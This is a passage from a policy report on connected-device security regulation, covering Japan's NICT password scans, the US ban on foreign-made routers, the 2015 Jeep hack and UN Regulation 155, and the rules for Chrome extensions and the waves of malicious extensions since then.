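These are rare direct measurements of the weakness. Of the devices that asked for a login, fewer than one in 200 accepted any of the 100 passwords on the list, which is surprisingly low. But the scan could not detect cameras behind a home router, weak passwords that were not on the list, or flaws that let an attacker in without a password.

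NICT widened its scanning between the two counts, so the rise to 2,249 does not mean that Japanese devices became fifteen times less secure. The second figure includes repeated scans over a longer period, so the same device could count more than once, and more providers had joined. In October 2020 NICT also expanded its list to about 600 combinations, which would have found more devices even if nothing else had changed. To show a trend, NICT would have needed to keep trying the original 100 combinations on the same group of addresses and report that result separately.

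Japan combined the scans with a rule for new products. Since April 2020, equipment that connects directly to the public internet, such as routers and some cameras, has had to restrict who can change its settings, accept software updates, and either come with a unique password or make the user replace the default one. The rule became part of an existing check, in which manufacturers must show that a product meets Japan's technical standards before they sell it. Britain's rules took effect four years later and still do not require devices to accept updates.

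The scans also outlasted their original legal deadline. Parliament renewed NICT's authority in 2023, and since April 2024 the programme has also looked for devices that have dangerous software flaws or are already infected. The programme therefore passes the five-year test, and its scope widened as attackers moved beyond passwords. Its effect on harm is less clear, because owners who receive a warning must still fix or replace the device themselves. But Japan's approach seems better than Germany's in one important respect, because the scans cover older devices in people's homes as well as the products on sale that the new rule covers.

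### The American ban on new foreign routers

In the United States, attention shifted from routers' security to their origin. The main target was TP-Link, a brand that began in China and now has an American company in California. In 2025, federal agencies investigated the company, and the Commerce Department proposed banning sales of its products. According to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, the department had still not published a planned rule on foreign networking equipment by March 2026.

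On 23 March 2026 the FCC, the agency behind the stalled Cyber Trust Mark, added all consumer routers produced abroad to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a threat to national security. New models on the list cannot get the approval they need for sale in the United States. The ban covers new routers designed, developed or manufactured in any foreign country, including allies. It affects nearly the whole industry, because nearly all consumer routers come from abroad (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers*, 2026).

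In a document that the FCC (2026) published with the decision, the government argued that the United States should not depend on other countries for equipment its economy and defence need, and that attackers had used foreign-made routers to reach American targets. It cited three Chinese hacking campaigns, Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon, which had targeted communications, energy, transport and water systems. It also cited Microsoft's discovery that hackers had used hijacked routers to steal information from Microsoft customers.

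The strongest argument for such a ban is that a foreign government might force a manufacturer to send malicious software to the millions of routers it updates. Inspecting a router before it is sold cannot rule out a malicious update later. China also requires companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government within two days, which could give its hackers early knowledge of them. These are serious concerns about companies subject to Chinese law, but they do little to justify a ban on routers from Taiwan or Germany.

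Critics reply that country of origin is a poor proxy for secure design. The government's own examples partly support them. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Volt Typhoon botnet the month before. It said most of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. Both companies are American, though they manufacture abroad. Salt Typhoon mainly targeted telephone companies' large routers, which the ban on consumer models does not cover. The problem in these cases was old or badly configured equipment, and a new American router could have it too a few years after its maker stopped supporting it.

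The statistics are also weak evidence that foreign-made routers are less secure. If 98 percent of the routers in American homes were foreign-made, and foreign and American routers were equally insecure, about 98 percent of hijacked routers would be foreign-made. To show that origin matters, the government would need to compare the rates at which attackers take over foreign and domestic routers. It would struggle to find enough domestic ones. Hively (2026) reported in *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made* that no fully American model existed.

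Companies can apply for a waiver of up to 18 months. On the application form, they must give details of their owners, directors, suppliers and the origin of every component, along with a plan to move production to the United States. They must also say who is responsible for software updates, but not how long the updates will continue, whether routers share a password, or how the company handles reports of flaws. Officials can request more information, so they may consider these things anyway, but the form itself encourages companies to move production rather than improve their software.

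*Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that ASUS received a waiver in September 2026 that lasts until March 2028. ASUS may well deserve the waiver, but it was still under an order for poor security when it received it. Netgear already had a waiver. TP-Link still did not have one by late November, although it planned to start assembling routers in Mississippi as early as 2027. Slashdot's *Trump Admin Still Won't Let TP-Link Sell Routers In US* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that the reviews take place in secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether security decided any of these cases.

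Under the ban, people can keep the routers they have, and shops can go on selling models that the FCC approved earlier, including TP-Link's. If newer models become scarce or expensive, some people will keep an old router for longer, which is the opposite of what the Volt Typhoon case suggests they should do. The ban could also have stopped security updates, because the FCC's rules generally prohibit changes to approved equipment once it is on the list. On the day it announced the ban, the agency had to issue a waiver, valid until at least March 2027, so that manufacturers could keep fixing the routers Americans already owned.

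## The 2015 Jeep hack and the rules for car security

Regulators found cars easier to reach than the insecure routers already in people's homes. In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles two days after *Wired* magazine reported that two researchers had taken remote control of a Jeep. Compulsory security rules for the wider industry took another seven years and came from a United Nations forum rather than the US Congress.

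### How the researchers reached the controls

Others had hacked cars before Charlie Miller of Twitter and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive. According to Valasek and Miller's *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), university researchers stopped a car's engine and interfered with its brakes in 2010 by sending messages over its internal network. Critics replied that anyone with that much access to a car could simply cut a cable. The same researchers did it remotely a year later but did not name the model. When Miller and Valasek then took over a Ford and a Toyota through a physical connection, Toyota answered that the industry focused on preventing remote attacks and that its own systems were "robust and secure".

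So they looked for a car they could attack from a distance and settled on the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Its entertainment system connected to the internet through Sprint's mobile network, and a channel left open by mistake accepted commands without a login. The researchers used this access to alter the software on a chip that linked the entertainment system to the car's internal network, which let them send messages to the parts that controlled the engine, brakes and steering. Some effects, such as turning the steering wheel, worked only at low speed. Fortune (2015) reported that the researchers demonstrated the attack by interfering with a Jeep on a highway from miles away while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* reporter who had volunteered, was driving it.

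The flaw has no known victims. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), in which the US road safety regulator closed its inquiry, lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA found 30 reports of thefts or malfunctions that owners thought hackers might have caused, 26 of them submitted after the article appeared. Most concerned features such as the radio or air conditioning, and NHTSA confirmed no hacking in any of them. The response is harder to judge than the response to the Windows worms because there were no known attacks for it to reduce.

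### From a free update to a recall

Fiat Chrysler had known about the open channel for eighteen months. According to the company's chronology (FCA US, 2015), an outside firm found it during a test in January 2014. The company began improving new cars that July, but did not release an update for 2013 and 2014 models until 16 July 2015. By then Miller and Valasek had been reporting flaws to the company for nine months and had warned that they would present their work at a conference in August.

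Fiat Chrysler planned to send dealers a bulletin and owners a letter offering a free update. On 21 July, the day the *Wired* article appeared, NHTSA asked for a formal safety recall, and two days later the company agreed. Sprint meanwhile blocked the channel across its network. The software fix was already available before the publicity, but the publicity probably helped turn an optional update into a recall. NHTSA had received the researchers' paper on 20 July, so it may have been responding to their evidence as much as to the press coverage.

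In a recall, the company has to notify owners, fix the problem for free and tell the regulator how many vehicles it has fixed. Fiat Chrysler posted owners a USB drive with the new software, which they could install themselves or take to a dealer. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows the progress:

| Report filed | Vehicles dealt with | Share of those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
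| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 98.6% |

Fiat Chrysler reported these figures, which include vehicles that turned out not to need the fix. Even so, 98.6 percent is remarkably high for a software update, given how rarely people update their routers. The company was still notifying owners in June 2017, long after the story had left the news.

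Sprint's block probably did more for safety than the recall, since it ended the long-distance threat within days and required nothing from owners. According to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), an attacker would then have had to be within about 30 metres, and only the roughly 3 percent of owners who paid for a mobile hot spot were exposed.

### Powers that other regulators lacked

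American law lets NHTSA order a recall for a vehicle safety defect even if the defect has not yet hurt anyone. The Federal Trade Commission had no such power over routers, and it lost part of its case against D-Link because it could not point to an injured consumer. Fiat Chrysler also knew where to send recall letters because every car has an identification number and a registered owner, while nobody keeps a similar list for cameras.

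NHTSA could also check the company's work. The day after the recall, it opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked and whether other vehicles had the same radio. In August Fiat Chrysler recalled another 7,810 vehicles, all Jeep Renegades.

The recall did not settle whether a security flaw legally counts as a defect. Fiat Chrysler told the regulator that it had not determined that a defect existed and was acting "in the interest of protecting its customers". Yet FCA US's notice to owners, *Radio Security Vulnerability*, said the company had decided there was a safety defect. No court had to resolve the question because Fiat Chrysler agreed to the recall, though a company with more to lose might have fought it.

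Car makers also had a stronger incentive than camera makers to secure their products, because a hijacked car could kill its buyer, which gave them good reason to fear for their sales. But the recall dealt with a known flaw in particular models and did not require Fiat Chrysler's competitors to look for flaws in their own cars.

### The bill that Congress did not pass

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Security and Privacy in Your Car Act (SPY Car Act) on 21 July 2015, the same day as the *Wired* article. The bill would have required NHTSA to write mandatory standards against hacking. *Sens. Blumenthal, Markey Introduce Legislation to Protect Drivers*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, also describes a "cyber dashboard", a rating system for buyers.

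ProPublica's *SPY Car Act of 2015* (2015) records no major action on the bill after the day it was introduced. The senators tried again in March 2017, according to EPIC's *Senators Markey and Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Protect Driver Privacy* (2017), and once more in a later Congress, but both attempts failed.

This case suggests that a crisis and a ready-made proposal are not always enough to produce a law. In Kingdon's theory, change also requires political will, and the recall may have weakened that will by making the problem look solved. The bill also combined security rules with privacy rules, including limits on using drivers' data for marketing. California's device law started with a similar combination and passed only after legislators removed most of the privacy provisions.

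NHTSA issued voluntary guidance instead. Some manufacturers came to value the researchers' skills, and by August 2025 Miller and Valasek both worked for General Motors, according to the programme for their talk *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* (Miller and Valasek, 2025).

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of car until a government authority has approved it. Many of the requirements come from a forum at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) with members from around the world. In June 2020 the forum adopted Regulation 155, which added cyber security to the conditions for approval. The EU made it compulsory for new types of vehicle in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. Great Britain followed for new types on 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

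UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to pass two checks:

- **The company.** It must show that it has a working system for finding risks, testing its vehicles, watching for attacks on cars it has already sold, and dealing with threats "within a reasonable timeframe". The authority then issues a certificate that lasts for at most three years.
- **The vehicle type.** The manufacturer must assess the risks to that type, including a long list of threats in the regulation, protect against them and test the protections. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle.

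The manufacturer must also report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. If it no longer meets the requirements, the authority must withdraw the certificate, and can then withdraw approval for the vehicles that depend on it. The manufacturer must manage risks from its suppliers too. This would have mattered for the Jeep, whose radio came from a supplier, Harman.

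Regulation 155 might well have prevented the Jeep hack, since a competent test before the car went on sale should have found the open channel. It would also have required Fiat Chrysler to deal with the flaw in cars already on the road. But the regulation asks only for action within a "reasonable" time and sets no deadline, so the company might have argued that eighteen months was reasonable for a flaw that nobody had exploited.

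The regulation is vague in this way throughout. Tetsuya Niikuni (2019), a Japanese vehicle safety researcher who co-chaired the group that drafted it, explained in a presentation that the draft contained no technical criteria, so the competence of the testing bodies would have to make up for their absence. Deciding whether a risk assessment is thorough takes judgment, so an authority in one country could be more lenient than one in another. To limit this, the regulation requires authorities to share their methods and gives the others a chance to object.

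The main advantage of approval is that, under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must show that a car meets the security requirements before selling it. Britain's device law requires no such approval, so a company can sell an insecure camera until an inspector happens to test it.

### Models withdrawn from sale

Several manufacturers decided that compliance was not worth the cost. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan, 718 Boxster and Cayman in the EU in spring 2024. It said that redeveloping the cars' electrical systems to comply would take too much time and money (BusinessLIVE, *Cybersecurity laws kill some petrol Porsche models in EU*, 2024). Volkswagen dropped the Up, a small car launched 12 years earlier, and the Transporter T6.1 van (Hogg, *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models*, 2024).

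Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end* (2023) reported that more than 20,000 Macans had been sold in Europe that year by December, and that fines for breaking the rules were up to €30,000 per vehicle. These withdrawals are strong evidence that Regulation 155 constrains manufacturers, much stronger than any available for the British device law.

These cases still make the regulation look somewhat tougher than it was. All of these models were old, and Porsche already planned electric replacements for the Macan and the 718, so it lost only the last part of their sales. Porsche also kept selling the petrol Macan outside the EU, including in Britain, so the EU's strict rule did little for buyers in those markets.

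### How much the regulation owes to the hack

The UN forum had begun work on automated driving before the hack. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Proposal for Terms of Reference of ITS/Automated Driving Informal Working Group* (2014), part of an online index of the forum's papers, shows that the forum endorsed a draft mandate for the group in November 2014. The group's first priority was to define levels of automation. As cars came to drive themselves, it would probably have had to consider hacking eventually, even without the Jeep hack.

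The timing suggests that the hack made this happen sooner. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists 73 documents from 2015, and none of those from before the hack has a title about cyber security. Earlier papers may have discussed the subject under other titles. Within four months of the hack, Germany, Japan and the Dutch vehicle authority had submitted papers on cyber security. Germany's paper already included draft guidelines, and the forum adopted guidelines in March 2017.

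Later events also kept the work going. In the presentation *Security Aspects of Intelligent Vehicle System*, Guichard (2017), a UN official, asked the audience to imagine the WannaCry ransomware hitting transport and said that this was "probably sufficient to justify immediate action". Niikuni, however, used the Jeep hack as the example of a past attack when explaining the draft regulation in 2019.

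A comparison between countries suggests that institutions mattered more than the crisis. The demonstration took place in the United States, and Matthews (2015) reported in *Jeep Hack* that the recall covered only American vehicles. Yet Congress passed nothing, while the EU and Japan adopted a binding rule. The comparison is imperfect because people all over the world saw the video. But the EU and Japan already approved cars before sale and had a forum where officials met several times a year, so they could add security to an existing process. In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, supporters of a similar rule would have had to create much of that process first.

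### Newer flaws and older cars

Researchers still find serious flaws in connected cars. In January 2025 two of them disclosed that a Subaru staff website had let them unlock and start customers' cars remotely and see where the cars had been over the previous year. Subaru had fixed the problem within a day of their report. Regulation 155 covers attacks through a manufacturer's servers, but even a company with a good system for managing risk can miss a flaw like this.

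Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly authorities enforce the regulation once a car is on sale. Manufacturers send yearly reports to the authority, and authorities share approvals through a secure database, but the regulation does not require anyone to publish the results. The forum is still maintaining the rule, however. GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026) shows that in April 2026 the forum's experts were discussing amendments on issues including which authority is responsible for a manufacturer's security system.

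The forum has found it harder to settle what happens to old cars. The regulation's duties are supposed to continue after production ends, until no vehicle of that type is still in use. In 2019 delegates argued about whether the forum had the power to require this, and GlobalAutoRegs records the British delegate calling the legal basis the key issue. The forum adopted the duty anyway, but in May 2026 Germany was again asking what its legal basis was and which authority should enforce it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production*. If the duty has no legal basis, a manufacturer could stop watching for attacks on a model as soon as production ends, even though people may drive those cars for another fifteen years.

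## Malicious browser extensions and the limits of store rules

Google reviews Chrome extensions before publishing them in the Chrome Web Store. It can change its rules without legislation, and Chrome can block extensions that break them from running. Extensions are therefore a good test of how much strong enforcement can achieve. Google has made three major changes to its rules since 2014 and developers have had to comply, yet malicious extensions have continued to appear in waves.

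### What an extension can read and change

Many common browser extensions, such as ad blockers, translators and grammar checkers, need wide access to do their job. A grammar checker has to read what people type, and the same access would let it copy a password or a private message. An extension can also alter pages, for instance by replacing a site's advertisements or changing a shopping link so that the extension's owner earns a commission. Some can copy the cookies that websites use to recognise logged-in users, which may let a thief enter an account without the password.

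Each extension has a manifest, a file in which the developer lists the permissions the extension needs. During installation, Chrome warns users about the more powerful permissions, such as access to their data on all websites. This warning is of limited use because good extensions often need the same access. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) found in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* that five of the ten most popular extensions were content blockers, which typically work on every page a person visits. People who have accepted the warning for an ad blocker have little reason to refuse it for the next extension.

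Permissions give reviewers some information. In the same study, malicious extensions had a median of four permissions for browser functions, compared with one for harmless extensions. But many malicious ones listed dozens of Google's addresses individually instead of requesting access to every site, perhaps to avoid the closer review that broad requests receive. Others need no special permission. *319 расширений Chrome перехватывают ваши поисковые запросы* (Antipov, 2026) describes extensions that take over a person's searches through an ordinary manifest setting.

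### Three routes to harm

Some extensions are malicious from the start. They usually also do what they promise, since working extensions earn better reviews. DomainTools' *Hidden Threats of Dual-Function Malware Found in Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes someone who had been creating malicious extensions since early 2024 and luring people to them through websites that posed as legitimate services, such as the AI company DeepSeek. The extensions generally seemed to work, but they also sent data to the attacker. Microsoft (2026) found an extension that used a web address resembling that of the AI search company Perplexity and redirected people's searches. Users rarely notice that an extension is malicious. Among the rated extensions that Hsu and colleagues studied, the median score was almost exactly five stars for both malicious and harmless ones.

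A criminal can also buy a popular extension and alter it. In January 2014 the blogger Amit Agarwal wrote that he had sold a small extension with more than 30,000 users for a four-figure sum, and that the buyer had then added advertising through an update. The extension had taken him about an hour to build. Many developers earn nothing from a free extension, so even a modest offer can be tempting. The buyer gets thousands of users who have already agreed to the extension's permissions.

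The third route is to hijack the developer's account. On Christmas Eve 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, which sells data protection software, received an e-mail that appeared to come from Google's store and threatened to remove the company's extension. The link led to a genuine Google page, where the employee unknowingly authorised an application that let the attackers publish new versions of the extension. The account's two-step login did not prevent this because the employee had granted the access. Google's review approved the attackers' version, which could steal cookies and logins. That version was available for about a day, and the extension had roughly 400,000 users. Investigators later connected the attack to a campaign against more than 30 other extensions.

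### Why one review is not enough

Chrome updates extensions without asking the user unless the new version needs permissions that would trigger a new warning. Someone who buys or hijacks an extension that can already read every page can therefore add spyware without triggering a prompt. Automatic updates protected many Windows computers from the worms, but in this case they let an attacker reach every user within hours.

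Google reviews updates too, but a reviewer can examine only the version the developer submits. An extension may wait several days before doing anything harmful, or change its behaviour on instructions from a remote server. Malwarebytes' *Millions of people spied on by malicious browser extensions* (2025) reports that some extensions were harmless for years before turning malicious. According to ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025), a group that researchers named ShadyPanda operated for seven years and reached 4.3 million installations. The group let its extensions gather users, then added malicious code in mid-2024. Google had previously verified one of them, Clean Master, as safe.

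### From forced installations to the store

In the early 2010s, the main problem was extensions that people had never chosen. Free Windows programs often added one during their own installation, and some malicious programs bypassed Chrome's request for confirmation. In March 2014, *A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* showed that a script could still silently install extensions in Chrome and Firefox.

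Google's response took effect that May. The standard version of Chrome for Windows began accepting extensions only from the Chrome Web Store and disabled any already installed from elsewhere. The change therefore applied to existing users at once, which no law on cameras or routers has done. A year later, Google reported that requests for help with removing unwanted extensions had fallen by 75 percent. The figure is Google's own and measures complaints rather than infections, but a drop that large is decent evidence that the rule worked against forced installations.

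Attackers had also been publishing through the store. Google researchers wrote in 2015 that they had detected 9,523 malicious extensions over three years, almost a tenth of all submissions. They removed half of these within 25 minutes, but a group of fewer than 100 that escaped immediate detection reached more than 50 million users.

The next major change was the end of inline installation, which since 2011 had let people install an extension from a button on a website without visiting the store. Honest developers liked the feature because it saved a step, but others used misleading prompts, such as telling visitors that they needed the extension to continue. In June 2018 Google said that most complaints about unwanted extensions came from confusing or deceptive uses of inline installation. It immediately stopped new extensions from using the feature and removed it completely by the end of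 the year. People now had to visit the store, where they could read a description and reviews before deciding.

Attackers adjusted by sending people to the store. Arntz (2026), in *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users*, describes a large group of search-hijacking extensions that spread this way. An advertisement offered help with a task, such as converting a PDF, and a separate page encouraged the visitor to install an extension. Visitors then installed it from Google's store, which probably made it look more trustworthy. Most of these extensions were unlisted, so anyone with the link could install them, but they did not appear in store searches.

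The store requirement is still in force after twelve years, and the end of inline installation after eight. They pass the enforcement and compliance tests more easily than any law on connected devices because the browser applies them automatically. But the attackers they stopped could reach the same people another way.

### Manifest V3

Google announced a more ambitious change in October 2018. Manifest V3, the third version of its rules for how extensions work, was a response to years of abuse rather than to one attack. Google did not retire the old version, V2, until 2025, almost seven years later, because it postponed the deadline several times. In July 2023, nearly 62 percent of extensions still used V2, according to Hsu and colleagues.

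*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes two main restrictions:

- **Code from elsewhere.** An extension may no longer download program code from a server and run it. Its code must be in the package that Google reviews.
- **Control over web traffic.** Under V2, an extension could inspect each request the browser made and decide on the spot whether to block or change it. Under V3, most extensions must give the browser a list of rules in advance, and the browser applies them.

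When a page tried to load an advertisement from ads.example under V2, Chrome would pause the request, show it to the ad blocker and wait for the ad blocker to allow or block it. Under V3, the ad blocker gives Chrome a rule in advance to block everything from ads.example, so the ad blocker does not need to see the individual request.

Google argued that the old method let too many extensions see everything people did online. In 2019 it said that 42 percent of the malicious extensions it had found since January 2018 used the programming interface for watching and changing traffic. It is hard to judge how strongly this figure supports V3 without knowing how many harmless extensions used the same interface. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, also pointed out that V3 still let extensions watch traffic and took away only the power to block it. The restriction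 therefore did little to hinder spying, but it took away the main tool of ad blockers.

The developer of uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, said that V3 could not support all of the extension's features and released a simpler version for Chrome. Critics also suspected Google's motives because the company earns most of its revenue from advertising. Google replied that it was changing how ad blockers worked, not banning them, and greatly raised its limit on the number of rules. Mozilla kept the old blocking method in Firefox, which suggests that a browser maker could ban outside code without restricting ad blockers.

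The fears about ad blocking now look somewhat exaggerated. In 2025, Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos compared ad blockers built for V2 and V3 and found that the V3 versions were not significantly less effective on the sites they tested. Their comparison does not show whether V3 will make it harder for ad blockers to keep up when advertisers change their methods. V3 can also restrict other protective tools. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) describes a defence in which the browser inserts a person's real password only when sending it. The researchers built it for V2 because V3 would have stopped the password manager from making its own safety check, leaving the browser as the only safeguard.

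V3's security benefits are also unclear. The ban on outside code should make review more useful, because reviewers can see all the code an extension is meant to run. But V3 extensions can still read pages with the user's permission, send what they find to a server and change the default search engine. V3 also does not stop developers from selling their extensions. Cyberhaven's extension already used V3 when attackers took it over.

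### How many people were exposed before V3 took over

Hsu and colleagues provide the best measurements of the earlier period. They used daily records of the store from ChromeStats, an outside service, to count extensions that Google removed for malware or policy violations between July 2020 and May 2023, along with some with known security flaws.

| Type of extension | Number | Users | Average time in the store |
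|---|---|---|---|
| Contained malware | 10,426 | 280 million | 380 days |
| Broke store policy | 15,404 | 63.3 million | Not given here |
| Had a known security flaw | 184 | 2.9 million | 1,248 days |

The total of about 346 million users counts people once for each extension they had, so it overstates the number of individuals. Most malicious extensions had few users, but a quarter had more than 5,000.

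The 380-day figure measures the time from an extension's last update to its removal. Hsu and colleagues treat it as a minimum, because an extension may have been malicious before its last update. But the figure could be too high in some cases, because an extension using Manifest V2 could become malicious after its last update by downloading new code. One extension, TeleApp, had gone eight and a half years without an update when Google flagged it as malware.

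An average of more than a year is compatible with the 2015 finding that Google removed half of all malicious extensions within 25 minutes. ChromeStats recorded the store once a day, so it would have missed many extensions that Google caught within hours. Google may have stopped most crude attempts quickly while the better ones survived for months or years.

Computing's *Google underplaying risk of compromised extensions to Chrome* contrasted these results with Google's claim that harmful code affected less than 1 percent of extensions. Google's own blog post had said something slightly different, that less than 1 percent of installations from the store in 2024 included malware. In the data from Hsu and colleagues, about 4 percent of extensions contained malware at some point in nearly three years. These figures cover different periods and count different things, so neither disproves the other.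 Even a low rate can affect many people. Chrome's extensions had about 1.6 billion active users, counting each person once per extension, and 1 percent of that is 16 million.

Google also seems to have missed some easy opportunities to catch extensions that broke its rules. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions with identical background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in that time. Another developer had 1,041 extensions removed for malware and still had 434 in the store. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) found that 86 percent of the extensions that broke the rules closely resembled ones Google had already reviewed. Harmless extensions often share code copied from a tutorial, so a store cannot remove every lookalike automatically, but it could send them for a closer check.

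### The waves since V2 ended

By 2026 Chrome's restrictions on outside code and traffic applied to almost everyone, but researchers kept finding malicious extensions.

| Reported in 2026 | Extensions | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| June | 119 on Microsoft Edge | 2.6 million downloads |
| June | 152 Chrome wallpaper extensions | 105,000 installations |
| July | ModHeader, on Chrome and Edge | 1.6 million installations |
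| August | 18 on Chrome and one on Edge | 80,000 users of the most popular one |
| October | 319 on Chrome | 13.4 million installations over a decade |

The Edge extensions were the most sophisticated. They posed as ad blockers, translators and similar tools, waited several days after installation, and then ran code hidden in images and fonts. Microsoft's *Inside StegoAd* (2026) says their operators mainly made money from advertising and shopping commissions, but could also steal Google passwords and second-step login codes. The operators used more than 90 throwaway developer accounts and returned within weeks, with new methods, whenever Google or Microsoft removed a group of their extensions. They also rebuilt some extensions for V3 using features it still allows. *Microsoft takes down over 100 malicious Edge extensions* (Hale, 2026) counts the 2.6 million as downloads since 2021, so fewer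 people may have been affected.

TechRepublic's *105K Chrome Installs Linked to Adware and Fake Google Traffic* (2026) reports that the wallpaper extensions used pictures of anime characters, football stars and cars, secretly collected information and generated fake traffic to earn advertising money. They resemble an earlier group of 863 related extensions, mostly for wallpapers, found by Hsu and colleagues. Google removed nearly all of that group for malware in October 2020. The 152 extensions in the 2026 case came from 38 developer accounts. Registering all 38 at Google's long-standing fee of $5 would have cost $190, so closing accounts does little to discourage this business.

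ModHeader shows that an extension's good reputation gives users little protection. Web developers use ModHeader to change technical details in the requests their browser sends. In July, *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that it had been sending the names of websites people visited to an outside server. Google and Microsoft removed it after researchers warned about it.

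The August extensions combined two of the routes to harm. Criminals had built 14 of them and bought the other five, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026). At first the extensions only did what they advertised, but over about six months the owners added malicious code through updates. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) reports that the extensions stole logins and emptied cryptocurrency wallets.

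The October group was the largest but probably did less damage per person. Tuckner's *Searchjacked* (2026) found that the extensions sent people's searches through the operators' servers before passing them to Yahoo or Bing, which paid the operators for the traffic. People still got real search results, but the operators could see every search. They could also have sent people to fake websites, though Tuckner found no evidence that they had. He had published a first list in April 2025. Eighteen months later, according to Europa Press' *Identifican 319 extensiones maliciosas de Chrome que manipulan las búsquedas* (2026), he added 264 extensions and warned that new websites and lures appear quickly when Google removes old extensions.

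These cases show that attackers can work within V3, but not how many it stopped, so they are too little evidence for TechSpot's suggestion that Google's hopes for V3 might be "wishful thinking". The October total also includes installations from years before V3 existed. More researchers are now looking for malicious extensions, and several work for companies that sell protection against them, such as Socket and Koi Security. A longer list of discoveries could mean that extensions are more dangerous or that researchers have got better at finding them. To measure V3's effect, someone would need to repeat the study by Hsu and colleagues on extensions published since 2025 and compare how many people installed malware and how long it stayed in the store.

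### What removal leaves behind

Outsiders often discover malicious extension campaigns. In 2020 Google removed 500 extensions with 1.7 million installations after a tip from an independent researcher and the security company Duo. Google said it did "regular sweeps" for similar extensions, but Sophos pointed out that these had not kept the 500 out of the store. In 2025 Koi Security found 18 malicious extensions with 2.3 million users by investigating a single colour picker, which had a verified badge and a featured place in the store.

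Removing an extension from a store, which is where news coverage usually ends, stops new installations but may leave existing copies running. Windows Central's *Millions of users were unknowingly tracked* reported that Google and Microsoft had confirmed removing ShadyPanda's extensions, but advised people to check their browsers anyway. Google says Chrome automatically switches off extensions it has marked as malware. For other policy violations, it may only recommend that the user remove them. After the August wave, TechSpot warned that people could remain exposed until they uninstalled the extensions themselves. TechRadar's *More malicious browser extensions uncovered* gave similar advice about 17 extensions, downloaded more than 840,000 times, from GhostPoster, a campaign that had resurfaced after an earlier exposure.

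Google is in a much better position than a camera maker, since it can reach almost every affected browser. When it removes an extension from its store for deceiving users, it could also switch the extension off in each browser until the user chooses to turn it back on. The main risk is that wrongly disabling an extension could interrupt the work of thousands of people.

### Why no special law followed

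No major government seems to have passed a security law specifically for browser extensions, although malicious extensions have affected far more people than the Jeep hack did. Nobody can fully explain this, but several features of the problem make it less surprising.

Malicious extensions usually cause small losses that are hard to notice. A person whose search passes through an extra server may lose some privacy but no money. When an extension takes a shopping commission, a retailer or another website loses the money. Some people lose savings from a cryptocurrency wallet, but they are scattered across many countries and may never learn which extension was responsible. All of these cases are less visible than the Dyn attack was.

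Most of the products are also free, so there is no sale for a consumer agency to reverse. A regulator would struggle to find many of the developers, who can use false names and open new accounts after a store removes their extensions. The companies that run the stores are easier to find, but they can answer a scandal within hours by deleting the extensions. The problem then seems fixed, which closes what Kingdon calls the policy window.

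Google and Microsoft have taken on much of a regulator's work by writing the rules, reviewing products and expelling developers. This gives politicians less reason to create an agency, especially as officials would find it hard to review thousands of new extensions a month. But a private regulator has its own interests. Google Ads was one of the networks that advertised the October search hijackers, so Google probably earned money from promoting extensions that its store should have kept out. Google also publishes much less about its inspections than a public agency could. If it regularly reported how long malicious extensions stayed in its store and how many people had them, outsiders could judge whether its reviews were improving.

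### General laws

Some existing laws do apply, including the EU's Digital Services Act. Since February 2024, it has required most online platforms to accept reports of illegal content and explain many of their removals. Its strictest duties cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In 2023 the European Commission put Google Play, the Android app store, in that group, but not the Chrome Web Store. The Act's one visible effect on extensions is that developers must now state whether they are traders and, if so, provide contact details, though a criminal can falsely claim to be a hobbyist. No public enforcement case under the Act appears to have involved a malicious extension.

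The EU's Cyber Resilience Act should cover many commercial extensions when its design rules take effect in December 2027. It may help when an honest developer leaves an extension insecure, but it is unlikely to deter someone who builds one to steal passwords.

Consumer law has worked better against an established company. In February 2024 the FTC, which had sued ASUS and D-Link, announced a settlement with the antivirus maker Avast. The FTC accused Avast of collecting people's browsing histories through its extensions and antivirus programs and selling them without proper consent, while promising to protect their privacy. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data for advertising. The FTC could use Avast's promises as evidence and collect the money because Avast was a real business, whereas the operators of the StegoAd extensions had only throwaway accounts.

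## What separates the safeguards that lasted from those that faded

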